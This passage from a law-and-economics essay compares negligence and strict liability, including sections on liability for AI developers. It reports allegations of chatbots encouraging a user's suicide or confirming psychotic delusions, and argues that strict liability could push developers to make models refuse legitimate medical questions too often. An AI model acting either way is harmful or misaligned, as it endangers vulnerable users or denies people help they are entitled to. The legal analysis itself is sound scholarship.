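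Negligence can also encourage more safety research early in the life of a technology. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models a monopolist that develops autonomous vehicles and decides how much to invest in safety, when to start selling and what to charge. The model is fitted to the American car market. In the model, a strict liability rule that raises long-term safety reduces short-term investment in safety and slows the spread of the vehicles. Negligence encourages the early investment without making the vehicles less safe in the long run. It may also have a benefit that the model leaves out. Society learns about some risks only once people are using a product, so a rule that delays its use delays the learning.

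De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, reach the opposite conclusion about the same technology. In their model, autonomous cars share the road with human drivers, who may buy one to avoid the effort of driving carefully and to shift liability to the manufacturer. Compared with negligence, strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers leads to more efficient research and wider adoption of the cars. The two papers model different markets. They also measure different things, since the most efficient amount of research need not be the largest or the earliest.

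Other models suggest that neither strict liability nor negligence is always better for innovation. *Strategic R&D Investment Under Liability Law*, by Endres and Friehe, studies two competing firms and finds that their incentive to do research under negligence depends on when the policy maker sets due care, whether each firm has its own standard, and how durable the precautions are. *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law* considers inventions that change both the cost of prevention and the probability of an accident. In that model, how the rules compare depends on the type of invention and on whether the regulator moves first. All this work is theoretical, and none of it measures how much research firms do under each rule. The argument that a strictly liable injurer has a reason to reduce residual harm seems solid, but it is much less certain that the injurer will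 do more research overall or do it sooner.

A legislature could also combine the two rules. *Liability for robots II* (2022) proposes that the operators and victims of robots should bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence, and that manufacturers, who are best able to design safer robots, should pay for accidents in which nobody was negligent.

### Inferring carelessness from the accident

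Under negligence law, a court that cannot observe a defendant's precautions can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. If a crane drops its load on the pavement on a calm day, a jury may reasonably conclude that somebody made a mistake, even if no witness can say what it was. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Under one traditional version of the doctrine, the victim must show that the harm came from something under the defendant's exclusive control. The test in the current Restatement is more flexible and depends on whether accidents of this type ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position are negligent. A victim who meets the test can take the case to a jury without identifying a particular careless act.

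How strongly an accident suggests that the haulier skipped a precaution depends on how well the precaution works and how many hauliers take it. Suppose half of all hauliers make the unseen check. Every 1,000 trips will lead to 25 accidents with the check and 40 without it. After an accident, the chance that the haulier skipped the check is 40 in 65, or about 62%. This is just enough for a court that decides on the balance of probabilities, but more than a third of the hauliers it holds liable will have made the check. If nine hauliers in ten make the check, the chance that the one in court skipped it is only 15%.

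Now suppose the check cuts the risk of an accident from 4% to 0.04%. If half of hauliers make the check, there is a 99% chance that a haulier who had an accident skipped it. If nine in ten make it, the chance is still 92%. The doctrine therefore works well for precautions that nearly always succeed, such as securing a load, and badly for those that only improve the odds, such as paying closer attention. Pelled's *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias* shows that when precautions are not very effective, a court's uncertainty about how much care was taken already makes injurers too cautious, and taking the accident as evidence of fault makes them more cautious still.

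The inference also changes what injurers do, and it can change what the haulier does even when it is unreliable. Suppose a jury can't tell whether the haulier made the check, but may decide after an accident that it must have done something wrong, even though it met the visible standard. The haulier then has some chance of having to pay. Making the check costs 1 and reduces its expected payments by 1.5 times that chance, so the haulier will make the check if the chance is above two-thirds.

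| Chance that a haulier who met the visible standard pays after an accident | Unseen check | Trips | Social gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary negligence) | Skipped | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | Skipped | 3 | 6 |
| 70% | Made | 3 | 7.5 |
| 100% (strict liability) | Made | 2 | 8 |

At 50%, a trip costs the haulier 3 + 2 = 5, which is too little to make the check worthwhile but enough to stop the fourth trip. At 70%, a trip costs 4 + 1.75 = 5.75 with the check and 5.8 without it, so the haulier makes the check. As the inference becomes more likely, negligence gradually turns into strict liability and produces the same benefits.

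Anything else that leaves careful injurers unsure of escaping liability has a similar effect. Craswell and Calfee modelled an uncertain standard of due care in 1986, and *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) cites their work to show that negligence and strict liability differ less than legal scholars tend to suppose. Che's model also has an uncertain standard, which may benefit society by giving injurers a relatively good incentive to take unobserved care. Shavell similarly notes in a footnote that injurers who think a court might overlook a precaution have some incentive to take it, but too little.

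The drawback is that a negligence verdict no longer gives reliable information about fault, although the law and the public will go on treating it as if it did. In the table, a haulier that has an accident is just as likely to pay if it made the check as if it skipped it. Where the chance is 70%, every haulier makes the check, yet courts still find most of those that have accidents negligent.

A court can go further and require the injurer to prove that it was careful. If the haulier cannot prove that it made the check, it pays for every accident, as it would under strict liability. If a cheap camera in the yard can record the check, the haulier has a reason to install one, make the check and escape liability. The court can then verify the precaution without gathering the evidence itself. But the haulier again pays nothing for residual harm. Leaving aside the price of the camera, each trip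 costs it 4, so it makes the third trip, which is worth 6, and would break even on the fourth, which is worth 4.

Res ipsa loquitur doesn't help with precautions that nobody has invented, and Parchomovsky and Stein argue that it discourages people from using new ones. A defendant who took conventional precautions can say that the accident happened despite proper care, but one who relied on an unfamiliar precaution instead can't easily say this, and looks negligent for leaving out the familiar one.

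### Malfunctioning AI models

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a version of this doctrine for foundation models, the general-purpose AI models behind today's chatbots and agents. The proposal is part of a qualified defence of negligence as the main rule for their developers. If a model encourages a user to commit suicide, or confirms the plainly false beliefs of a user with psychosis, Ramakrishnan thinks the victim should not have to find out what the developer did wrong. Such a malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

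A judge could put this into effect in two ways. The weaker is to allow, but not require, the jury to find the developer negligent on the evidence of the malfunction alone. The stronger is to tell the jury to find for the victim unless the developer shows it was probably not negligent. Many American states already allow something like the weaker version when an ordinary product clearly malfunctions.

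The court still has to decide what counts as a malfunction. The traditional test of exclusive control does little to identify accidents that suggest negligence, so Ramakrishnan offers two others. Under the first, a malfunction is behaviour that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, such as a crime. Under the second, it is behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety held by users or other people. With either test, the court can start by judging what the model did by familiar standards, without first working out how a careful company trains and tests a model.

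This matters in practice because the developer knows far more than anyone else about its methods, including the precautions it could hide. Victims may also struggle to find expert witnesses. Many independent specialists used to work for the leading AI companies, and Ramakrishnan supposes that many still own shares or options in them. Organisations that test models depend on the same companies for access, so they have reason not to offend them.

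Ramakrishnan accepts that the doctrine would bring negligence closer to strict liability and lose some of negligence's advantages. One advantage is that victims who have to prove carelessness must investigate the company's decisions, and what they find can damage its reputation and prompt regulators to act. They would have less need to investigate if they could rely on the malfunction instead. Ramakrishnan doubts that much would be lost, because juries tend to award more when a defendant has behaved badly, which gives victims a reason to keep looking for evidence of it. For example, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, is suing the AI company OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged encouragement. Their complaint also alleges that the company rushed the chatbot to market over the objections of some safety researchers. Ramakrishnan also thinks it is wrong to make a victim with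 a good case bear extra costs so that the public can learn more.

The doctrine would cover many precautions that courts cannot see, but only where failing to take them leads to behaviour that is plainly wrong. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice than it should may do great harm in total without giving any single answer that a court would call a malfunction. In such cases, victims would again have to prove what the developer should have done.

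Even after an obvious malfunction, a developer could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan counts this as an advantage over strict liability, because a company's lawyers can tell its managers that following or exceeding best practice will give them some protection. The same defense also makes the doctrine weaker than strict liability, because a company that can protect itself by following best practice has little reason to pay for research into safeguards that are not yet part of it.

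## Where care ends and activity begins

Courts applying negligence judge how carefully a haulier drives, but not usually how much it drives. The argument so far has treated care and activity as different things, but people can often describe the same choice as either. Ramakrishnan's example of excessive activity is a truck driver who puts more pedestrians at risk by taking a long route to the grocery store because it is a bit prettier than a much shorter one. But Shavell counts the choice of route among a driver's precautions.

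Taking the prettier route can count as more activity or as less care, depending on the unit of activity. Suppose the short route is 10 miles long, the pretty one is 15, and each mile causes expected harm of 0.4. If the unit is a mile, a driver who takes the pretty route drives 50% more and is just as careful. If the unit is a trip, the driver makes one trip either way but takes less care on the pretty route, because the expected harm per trip rises from 4 to 6. In Shavell's model, total expected harm is the number of units multiplied by the expected harm from each, so changing the unit moves risk from one factor to the other without changing the total.

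The driver's incentives don't depend on the description either. Suppose the view is worth 1 to the driver, net of time and fuel, and the detour adds 2 to expected harm. A strictly liable driver takes the short route. Under negligence, the driver takes the short route if a court would count the detour as careless, and takes the detour if it wouldn't.

Gilles (1992), in *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels*, used this overlap to criticise the standard account. In Gilles's view, care and activity overlap when an activity has a close substitute, such as cycling instead of driving. Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, goes further and argues that the two are always interchangeable. In one example, a man can cycle home along a long, safe track or a shorter, more dangerous highway. If he takes the track more often, he cycles less on the highway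 and also spends extra time on a precaution. Similarly, a railway that runs fewer trains between two cities reduces its activity and also takes an expensive step to prevent accidents.

### Defining activity by what courts leave out

Dari Mattiacci therefore defines care as the precautions that courts consider when they decide whether someone was negligent, and activity as the precautions they don't consider. The cyclist's choice to take the highway is care if a court would ask about it, and activity otherwise. A driver's glances in the mirror are activity, because no court can check them. This is an odd use of the word, but it groups choices that have the same effect under negligence. A driver who skips the mirrors and one who makes a pointless trip both escape liability if they otherwise take due care.

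The definition also makes it trivially true that negligence does not control activity. Shavell's proofs still hold, but they don't show which choices courts ignore. We have to find that out by looking at what courts do, not by calling a choice "activity."

According to Dari Mattiacci, courts leave some precautions out of their inquiry mainly because of cost. Each extra precaution a court examines makes the inquiry more expensive, so the court should examine it only if the improvement in people's behaviour is worth more than the added expense. Suppose every driver would take the pretty route unless courts asked about it. Asking would save society 1 per trip, or 100 over a hundred trips. If each accident does harm of 100, those trips lead to four accidents even on the short route. Asking about the route is therefore worthwhile if it adds 20 to the cost of each case, or 80 in all, but not if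 it adds 30, or 120 in all.

The line between care and activity can therefore move. If every lorry carried a tracker, a court could easily find out which road the driver took, and might start to treat the choice of route as part of due care. Dari Mattiacci uses the same reasoning to explain why legal systems tend to begin with strict liability and turn to negligence as courts get better at judging conduct. Strict liability then remains where an injurer's choices greatly affect the risk but are still hard to verify.

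### How courts treat the decision to do something at all

Gilles argued that American negligence law already regulates activity "to a considerably greater extent than has previously been recognized". As Dari Mattiacci reports the argument, courts do this partly through general rules. A court may be unable to find out how much one defendant valued a particular journey. But it can adopt a rule for everyone about whether a type of activity is reasonable at a certain time or place, such as driving on a mountain road when it is icy.

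Courts have also weighed the purpose of a risky act. In an 1871 New York case, a train killed a man who had gone onto the tracks to save a child. The jury found that he had not been careless. Dari Mattiacci cites a 1915 article by Terry suggesting that the result would have been different if the man had been trying to save a kitten.

Courts find it much harder to judge how often somebody should do something. One reason is that a victim must normally show that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury. Even if a court established that a haulier should have made two trips instead of four, an injured pedestrian would still have to show that the accident happened on one of the two extra trips. This problem would not arise if the haulier should have made no trips at all, because any accident would then result from the mistake. Negligence should therefore work better for decisions about whether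 to do something than for decisions about how much of it to do.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a decision of this sort in *Bolton v Stone* (1951). Bessie Stone was standing in the road outside her house in 1947 when a cricket ball hit her. It had travelled almost 100 yards and cleared a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. The evidence suggested that balls had reached the road about six times in 38 years. The House of Lords found that the cricket club was not negligent. Lord Porter reasoned that life involves some risk even when people take all due care, and that failing to guard against an injury is negligent only if the injury is fairly probable. Lord Reid added that if cricket could not be played at a ground without putting people in real danger, it "should not be played there at all".

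Lord Reid's approach differs from the Hand formula. According to a summary by Casebriefs, a study site for law students, Reid thought a court should consider how likely and how serious an injury was, but not how difficult it would be to prevent. A court following Reid only has to decide whether the risk is substantial. It does not need to know what cricket is worth to the players, which Shavell expects courts not to know. But this test treats valuable and worthless activities alike, and a club whose risk is small enough can play as often as it likes without paying anyone. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021), the English High Court reaffirmed the case in November 2020 after a lower court tried to distinguish it.

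American courts have faced a similar question about products. *Lance v. Wyeth*, decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in 2014, concerned Redux, a diet drug that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in April 1996 with a prominent warning about pulmonary hypertension, a dangerous lung condition. Catherine Lance took it for several months in 1997, before Wyeth and the agency withdrew it that September, and she died of the condition in 2004. Her mother argued that the drug was too dangerous for anyone to take, whatever the warning, and did not challenge the warning itself.

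Wyeth replied that people could sue a drug company only over impurities or inadequate warnings. The court disagreed by four votes to two, holding that a company's duty of care can require it to give a warning, give a stronger one, or not sell the drug at all. A company breaches that duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The court also said that Pennsylvania law does not always require a victim to identify a safer alternative design. A court can therefore treat a sale as careless even if the only way to prevent the harm was not to sell the product.

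The court decided only that the claim could go ahead, and it acknowledged that Wyeth might have taken sufficient measures. It also accepted that the question would be harder if a drug still had official approval and doctors were still prescribing it. A drug that is "too harmful for anyone" is an extreme case, since the right number of sales is zero. A court needs much less information to conclude that than to decide how many people should take a drug that helps some patients and harms others. The court left open whether Pennsylvania law might go further.

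Richard Posner, who first suggested the activity argument, later had to apply it as a judge. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car had leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, at a rail yard near Chicago. The clean-up cost almost a million dollars, and the yard's operator argued that the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical should be strictly liable. Posner explained that when extra care would be futile, strict liability gives people a reason to move, change or reduce a dangerous activity. But his court ruled against strict liability in this case, because the leak seemed to result from somebody's failure to maintain or inspect the car properly, and ordinary care could have prevented it. Rerouting the chemical did not look promising either, since the main railway lines meet in large cities, and a longer route around them could make an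 accident more likely.

If due care would remove nearly all the risk, little harm remains for strict liability to discourage, so Posner's conclusion is consistent with the economic theory. His reasoning about routes fits the theory less well. Under strict liability, the shipper would have had to work out whether a detour was worthwhile, and would have kept to the usual route if it wasn't. Posner instead considered the detour himself before deciding that negligence was good enough. A judge who chooses between the rules case by case may therefore need some of the information that strict liability is supposed to make unnecessary.

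### Whether releasing an AI model can be negligent

Legal scholars now disagree about whether negligence law can cover a developer's decision to release an AI model. Suppose a developer applies every known safeguard, but the model might still cause serious harm in ways nobody can predict. If it does, could a court find the developer careless for releasing it?

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to judge AI companies much as they judge drivers. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians or whether the advantages of such a heavy vehicle justified the extra danger. Weil thinks they will likewise ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build that type of system when so little is known about how to make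 it safe.

Weil's 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, makes the point more strongly. Ramakrishnan quotes it as arguing that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court cannot name any reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. Weil would instead apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Shavell notes that courts generally reserve this form of liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon.

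Weil's argument rests on three premises, which need different kinds of evidence. The first, a claim about the state of AI research, is that some dangerous behaviour will get past every known safeguard. Ramakrishnan's reply does not depend on denying this premise.

The second premise, that negligence cannot treat the release itself as careless, is about legal doctrine, and Ramakrishnan rejects it. Citing Gilles, Ramakrishnan argues that a risky release could equally count as too much activity or as a lack of care in developing and releasing models, and that the second description is if anything more natural. Ramakrishnan also argues, citing *Bolton* and *Lance*, that the label doesn't matter, because a court can find it negligent to do something that nobody can do without unreasonable risk.

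Ramakrishnan seems to be right about the doctrine. There was "no precaution" only if holding the model back doesn't count as one, and the court in *Lance* held that it can. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common, so a developer would not have a complete defence just because every other company releases similar models. Weil may agree with much of this. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil said that the narrow inquiry is "not part of the black letter doctrine" but describes what courts tend to do in practice.

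The third premise is Weil's prediction that judges will treat the release of a model as they treat a car journey. The current Restatement offers some support, since it describes negligence claims about a whole activity as uncommon. It also suggests that when a victim claims it was negligent to make a product at all, a court may consider the wider social consequences in deciding whether the maker owed a duty of care. If the judge finds no duty, the case never reaches a jury.

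Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes dismiss such claims, but predicts that they will seldom do so when an AI model behaves shockingly. Society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, even on some trips that would be hard to justify, but Ramakrishnan sees no similar acceptance of releasing a model that nobody knows how to control and that may therefore do serious harm. Juries may also not care about the economists' distinction. Under California's standard instruction, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. A developer that told a jury it had no way to make a dangerous model safer might even have to pay punitive damages, which courts can impose for reckless indifference to other people.

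Ramakrishnan also reviewed AI companies' defences so far and found no case in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The companies have all said they took reasonable precautions. In the Raine case, for example, OpenAI answered that it had thoroughly tested the model, including for risks to users' mental health, and had built in safeguards.

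This evidence is less useful for settling the dispute than it first appears, because Weil's theory predicts the same pleadings. If Weil is right that courts look only at established safety practices, a developer's best defence is that it followed them. The early cases are also a poor test. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, his family can point to precautions the company might have taken, such as longer testing or better monitoring of distressed users. A better test would be a case in which the developer proved that it had used every known safeguard and the victim argued that it should still have delayed release.

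In such a case, the outcome would probably depend on how useful the model was. If it had few benefits and did something outrageous, a judge might well let a jury decide whether releasing it was careless. Judges may be more reluctant if millions of people rely on the model and the danger was one of many uncertain risks. Ramakrishnan concedes that judges may even need to dismiss many misuse claims early, to avoid discouraging companies from releasing useful models.

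A court willing to judge the release would still have to ask the right question about it. Suppose a developer can withhold a model, release it to a limited group, or release it to everyone. Suppose also that all known safeguards cost 5 in total and that the developer collects the model's full value. The figures are invented.

| Release | Value of the model | Cost of safeguards | Expected harm | Gain to society (and to a strictly liable developer) | Developer's gain if it pays no damages |
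|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited | 30 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Full | 50 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 45 |

A strictly liable developer chooses the limited release. If courts ask only about safeguards, as Weil predicts, the developer installs them and releases the model to everyone. It does the same if courts also ask whether it should have released the model at all, because a full release is worth 50 and costs society only 45. If the expected harm from a full release were 60, courts could tell from that question alone that the release was a mistake.

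A court would have to compare the full release with the limited one. On the table's figures, the wider release added 20 in value and 30 in expected harm. The court would need to know what the extra users gained and how much danger they added. Under strict liability, the developer would have to estimate this for itself. A victim might also have to show that one of the extra users caused the harm, because even the limited release would have caused some harm.

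## Victims' conduct, outside benefits and harm out of proportion to activity

In the basic model, a strictly liable injurer makes the right choices because its own gains and losses match society's. They no longer match if victims also affect the risk, or if the activity benefits people who don't pay for it. Another difficulty arises when doubling an activity more than doubles the harm, because the right level of care then depends on how much of the activity there is.

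### When victims can also prevent accidents

A cyclist can reduce the risk of an accident by fitting lights or by riding less often. If the haulier must compensate every cyclist it injures, cyclists have no financial reason to do either. The law usually addresses this with the defence of contributory negligence, under which an injurer owes nothing if the victim failed to take due care. (Under comparative negligence, the victim's carelessness only reduces the payment.) Shavell shows that strict liability always works better with the contributory negligence defence than without it, because victims will then take due care to be sure of compensation.

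But the defence brings back a problem that strict liability was supposed to avoid, because the court has to decide what a careful cyclist would do, even though it no longer has to decide this for the haulier. It will miss some of the victim's precautions, just as it misses some of the injurer's under negligence. Shavell's examples are a pedestrian wearing reflective clothing at night or taking extra care at a crossing where drivers can't see well.

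The defence also doesn't limit how often victims expose themselves to danger. In another of Shavell's examples, a walk along a road is worth $50 to a pedestrian, who must spend $10 on care and will still face expected harm of $70. The walk costs society $80, so the pedestrian should stay at home. Under negligence, drivers take due care and owe nothing, so the pedestrian bears the harm and stays at home. Under strict liability with the defence, a careful pedestrian expects full compensation for any harm and takes the walk, because it is worth more than the $10 spent on care.

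Each rule therefore leaves one side doing too much. Imagine a haulier and a cyclist who use the same lane and both take due care. After subtracting the cost of that care, the haulier's first trip of the day is worth 20 and a second is worth 1. The cyclist's first ride is worth 20 and a second is worth 3. Each pairing of a trip with a ride causes expected harm of 8, so two trips and one ride cause expected harm of 16.

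| | Trips | Rides | Total value | Expected harm | Social gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 1 | 1 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Negligence | 2 | 1 | 41 | 16 | 25 |
| Strict liability with the defence | 1 | 2 | 43 | 16 | 27 |

Under negligence, the haulier makes a second trip worth only 1 because the cyclist will bear the harm, while the cyclist takes a second ride worth only 3 under strict liability because the haulier will pay for the harm.

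### Why no liability rule controls both activities

Shavell proved that ordinary liability law cannot solve this problem. His proof covers every rule that bases the injurer's payment on the victim's losses and on how careful the two parties were.

Suppose the haulier makes s trips, the cyclist takes r rides, and each combination of a trip and a ride causes expected harm L when both take the right care. Total expected harm is then srL. Any liability rule makes the haulier pay some average amount q for each combination and leaves the cyclist to bear the rest, L − q.

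An extra trip adds rL to expected harm and costs the haulier rq in damages. The haulier chooses the right number of trips only if these amounts are equal, so q must equal L. An extra ride adds sL to expected harm, and the cyclist bears s(L − q) of it. The cyclist chooses the right number of rides only if he or she bears all of it, so q must be zero. No value of q meets both conditions unless there is no residual harm.

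Both parties need to face the whole loss, but damages only move it from one to the other. Shavell notes that a tax could make both face it. If courts applied negligence and the state also taxed each trip an amount equal to the residual harm it causes, victims would bear their own losses and the haulier would pay the same amount in tax. The state wouldn't need to know what trips are worth, but it would need to count them and estimate the harm from each one in advance.

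By the same logic, the haulier could pay the state, instead of the cyclist, a fine equal to the harm after each accident. Both parties would then face the whole loss, and the court would need no standard of care for either. However, victims would go uncompensated and would have little reason to report accidents. The impossibility result comes from using one payment both to deter injurers and to compensate victims, so it does not apply to a penalty that compensates nobody.

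### Which side should bear the residual harm

If only damages are available, Shavell describes choosing between negligence and strict liability with the defence as choosing "the lesser of two evils". The side whose activity it is more important to reduce should bear the residual harm. In the example, an extra trip and an extra ride each add 8 to expected harm, but the trip is worth less, so strict liability does better. If the second trip were worth 5 instead of 1, the social gain under negligence would rise to 29, and negligence would do better.

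This rule of thumb requires some idea of what activities are worth, which courts find hard to judge. But a court or legislature can make the comparison once for a whole class of accidents, and sometimes the answer is fairly clear. Shavell points out that activities already under strict liability, such as keeping wild animals, are distinctive and risky, while their victims are usually doing ordinary things. It makes more sense to discourage people from keeping wild animals than to rely mainly on their neighbours going out less.

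In the 2018 article, Shavell argues that injurers' conduct usually matters more than victims'. A blasting firm can take many precautions, some of them hard for a court to judge. Its neighbours can do little except keep away and protect their property, and a court can judge those precautions fairly well. Victims who could be badly hurt also have a strong reason to be careful whatever the law does, since money can't fully make up for a serious injury. Shavell presents this as an empirical intuition, without measurements, and accepts that the point about injury doesn't apply where only property is at risk.

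The argument is also weaker for products that owners can use as often as they like, such as the power lawnmower in Shavell's example. Under strict liability with the defence, people buy the right number of mowers because the price covers the expected injuries. But once they own one, each extra mowing adds to the maker's expected payments and not to their own costs, so they mow too often. Negligence avoids this if buyers know at least the average risk. If they misjudge it, no liability rule leads to the right result.

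### Sharing the residual harm

A court could also divide the loss when neither side was careless. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, trace this idea to seventeenth-century legal thinkers such as Hugo Grotius, who saw no reason why an innocent victim or an innocent injurer should bear the whole loss. Economists long resisted the idea because they thought anyone who bore only part of a loss would take too little care.

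That objection fails if only careful parties share the loss. In the earlier haulier example, moderate care costs 3 per trip and leaves expected harm of 4. If the haulier bears half of that harm, its total cost with moderate care is 3 + 2 = 5. With high care, the total is 7 + 1 = 8. If it takes no care, it is negligent and expects to pay the full 10. It therefore still chooses moderate care.

Sharing the harm can also improve activity levels. If the haulier and the cyclist on the lane each bear half of it, a second journey by either would add 4 to that person's share. It is worth only 1 to the haulier and 3 to the cyclist, so neither makes one, and society gets the full gain of 32. This does not contradict Shavell's proof, which concerns rules that must work whatever the activities are worth. If the second ride were worth 5, the cyclist would take it, and sharing would do no better than strict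 liability. If the two could adjust their travel a little at a time, each would stop when another mile was worth only half the harm it caused, and both would travel too far.

Carbonara and colleagues find that sharing the loss is most attractive when neither party is clearly better placed to reduce the risk. Sharing can also help people who dislike risk, because it works as a kind of mutual insurance that, unlike ordinary liability insurance, doesn't weaken their incentive to take care.

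Sharing has a serious drawback, though, for an evaluator who can't define good conduct. The court must judge the care of both sides, and the injurer has less reason to take precautions that the court can't see. In the earlier example, the haulier could make a check in the yard that cost 1 and reduced expected harm by 1.5. A haulier that bears only half of the harm would spend 1 to save 0.75, so it skips the check.

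### When people endanger each other

Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, asks when we should reduce injurers' activity instead of victims', and why we shouldn't hold both strictly liable. In Hylton's model, the choice between negligence and strict liability depends partly on whether people impose similar risks on each other and on how much of an activity's benefits and risks fall on outsiders.

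Strict liability can reduce harm even when risks are mutual and the payments roughly cancel out. Shavell considers a community of farmers who burn their fields to clear underbrush and sometimes set fire to a neighbour's land. Over time, each might pay out about as much as they receive. But suppose each farmer could prevent $500 a year in fire losses by taking a precaution that costs $100 and that courts can't observe. Under negligence, nobody takes it and each farmer loses $500 a year. Under strict liability, everyone takes it, because they would otherwise have to pay for the fires they cause, and each is $400 better off.

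### Activities that benefit outsiders

A railway that serves a town can't charge each resident everything the line is worth to them, so the town gains more than the railway earns. If the railway also has to pay for all the harm it does, it will run too few trains.

Suppose each of the haulier's trips brings a benefit of b to people who don't pay for it. In the notation used earlier, an extra trip is worthwhile until

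u′(s) + b = m + p(m)h.

A strictly liable haulier ignores the outside benefit, b, and so makes too few trips. Under negligence it also ignores the residual harm, so it makes the right number of trips only if b equals that harm. If b is larger, it makes too few trips even under negligence.

With the earlier figures, a strictly liable haulier makes two trips and one under negligence makes four. Each trip causes residual harm of 4.

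| Outside benefit per trip | Social gain under strict liability (2 trips) | Social gain under negligence (4 trips) | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 19 | 19 |

Negligence in effect gives the haulier a discount of 4 on every trip, regardless of what outsiders gain. In this example, that discount is better than none when the outside benefit exceeds half the residual harm.

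Shavell answers that the state should subsidise the benefit and keep strict liability for the harm. If a blasting job does $5,000 of harm and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefit, the firm should pay a net $4,000. It would pay $5,000 under strict liability alone and nothing under negligence, but strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy brings its net payment to $4,000.

### Useful answers from AI models

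Ramakrishnan thinks outside benefits are a strong reason not to make AI developers strictly liable in general. Foundation models have so many uses that they are especially likely to help people in ways their developers can't charge for.

One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a chatbot that helps doctors or patients with diagnosis. Suppose it suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies as a result. A developer that had to pay for every such death, even when it was not at fault, might not offer diagnosis at all. In another example, a developer must decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it may train the model to refuse far too often.

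An old reply, which an English judge gave in *Powell v Fall* (1880) about the owners of dangerous machines, is that a business that can't pay for the damage it does should close. Ramakrishnan responds that markets don't work well enough for this to be a safe test, since liability has probably driven some vaccines from the market or reduced their production. Liability can also change what a business sells and to whom. A developer might sell only to companies because members of the public who use chatbots are more likely to have mental health problems, or keep selling to everyone but make its model less helpful.

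Weil, like Shavell, would use subsidies to deal with outside benefits, and suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that produce them. Ramakrishnan doubts that officials could work out the right amounts for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. Another objection is that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the developer treats any particular request.

Suppose an answer about a safe dose brings a benefit of 10, of which the developer collects 1, and causes expected harm of 2. Society gains 8 if the model answers, but a strictly liable developer loses 1, so it trains the model to refuse. A grant of a million for AI research doesn't help, because the developer keeps the grant and still saves 1 by refusing. A payment of 9 for each such answer would work, but somebody would have to decide which answers qualify and how much each is worth. Ramakrishnan thinks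 such a scheme would require great expertise and is unlikely to be adopted soon.

This is a strong argument against relying on general subsidies. It also means that strict liability leaves the evaluator with more to judge than it seemed to. To correct the developer's incentives, an official would have to judge the value of particular kinds of answer, which is close to saying how the model should behave.

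Ramakrishnan's objection is weaker where users can pay for what they get. A doctor may well pay more for a model that answers questions about doses, and if the extra revenue exceeds 2 per answer, a strictly liable developer will provide them. The benefit is external only to the extent that the developer can't charge for it. The objection is therefore strongest for free services and for benefits that reach people other than the user.

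Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a developer liable only for unjustified answers has no reason to suppress justified ones. But a court then has to decide how freely a model should discuss medicines. If it sets the standard too strictly, the developer will again have reason to make the model refuse.

A narrower proposal is to impose strict liability only for harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new pathogens. It would not cover most medical answers. Ramakrishnan objects that even dangerous capabilities can bring large outside benefits. A model that is good at attacking computer systems may also help people defend them, and if attackers already have similar models, releasing another could do more good than harm. Courts would also have to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. Finding flaws in sophisticated software is more dangerous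 than finding them in simple software, but there is no obvious threshold between them.

### How negligence can lead to too little activity

In the models so far, doubling the number of trips doubles the expected harm. Shavell considers this assumption natural when an activity repeats the same thing, and notes that the main results would hold without it. A single injurer that pays for all the harm it does to strangers still has the right incentives, however the harm varies with its activity. A court applying negligence has a harder task, because the right level of care may then depend on how much the injurer does.

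Gilo's *Negligence and insufficient activity* shows that a negligence rule can then lead to too little activity as well as too little care. In one example, a factory can eliminate its pollution by raising its smokestack for $120, however much it produces. At low output it earns $1,000 and does $110 of harm. At high output it earns $1,100 and does $130 of harm.

| Output | Smokestack | Harm | Gain to society (and to a strictly liable factory) | Factory's gain under negligence |
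|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Not raised | $110 | $890 | $1,000 |
| Low | Raised | $0 | $880 | $880 |
| High | Not raised | $130 | $970 | $970 |
| High | Raised | $0 | $980 | $980 |

Under the Hand formula, the factory doesn't have to raise the smokestack at low output, because doing so would cost $120 and prevent only $110 of harm. It can pollute without paying anyone. If it produced more, due care would include raising the smokestack, and the extra $100 of earnings wouldn't cover the $120 cost. So the factory keeps its output low and earns $1,000, although society would gain $90 more if it expanded and raised the smokestack.

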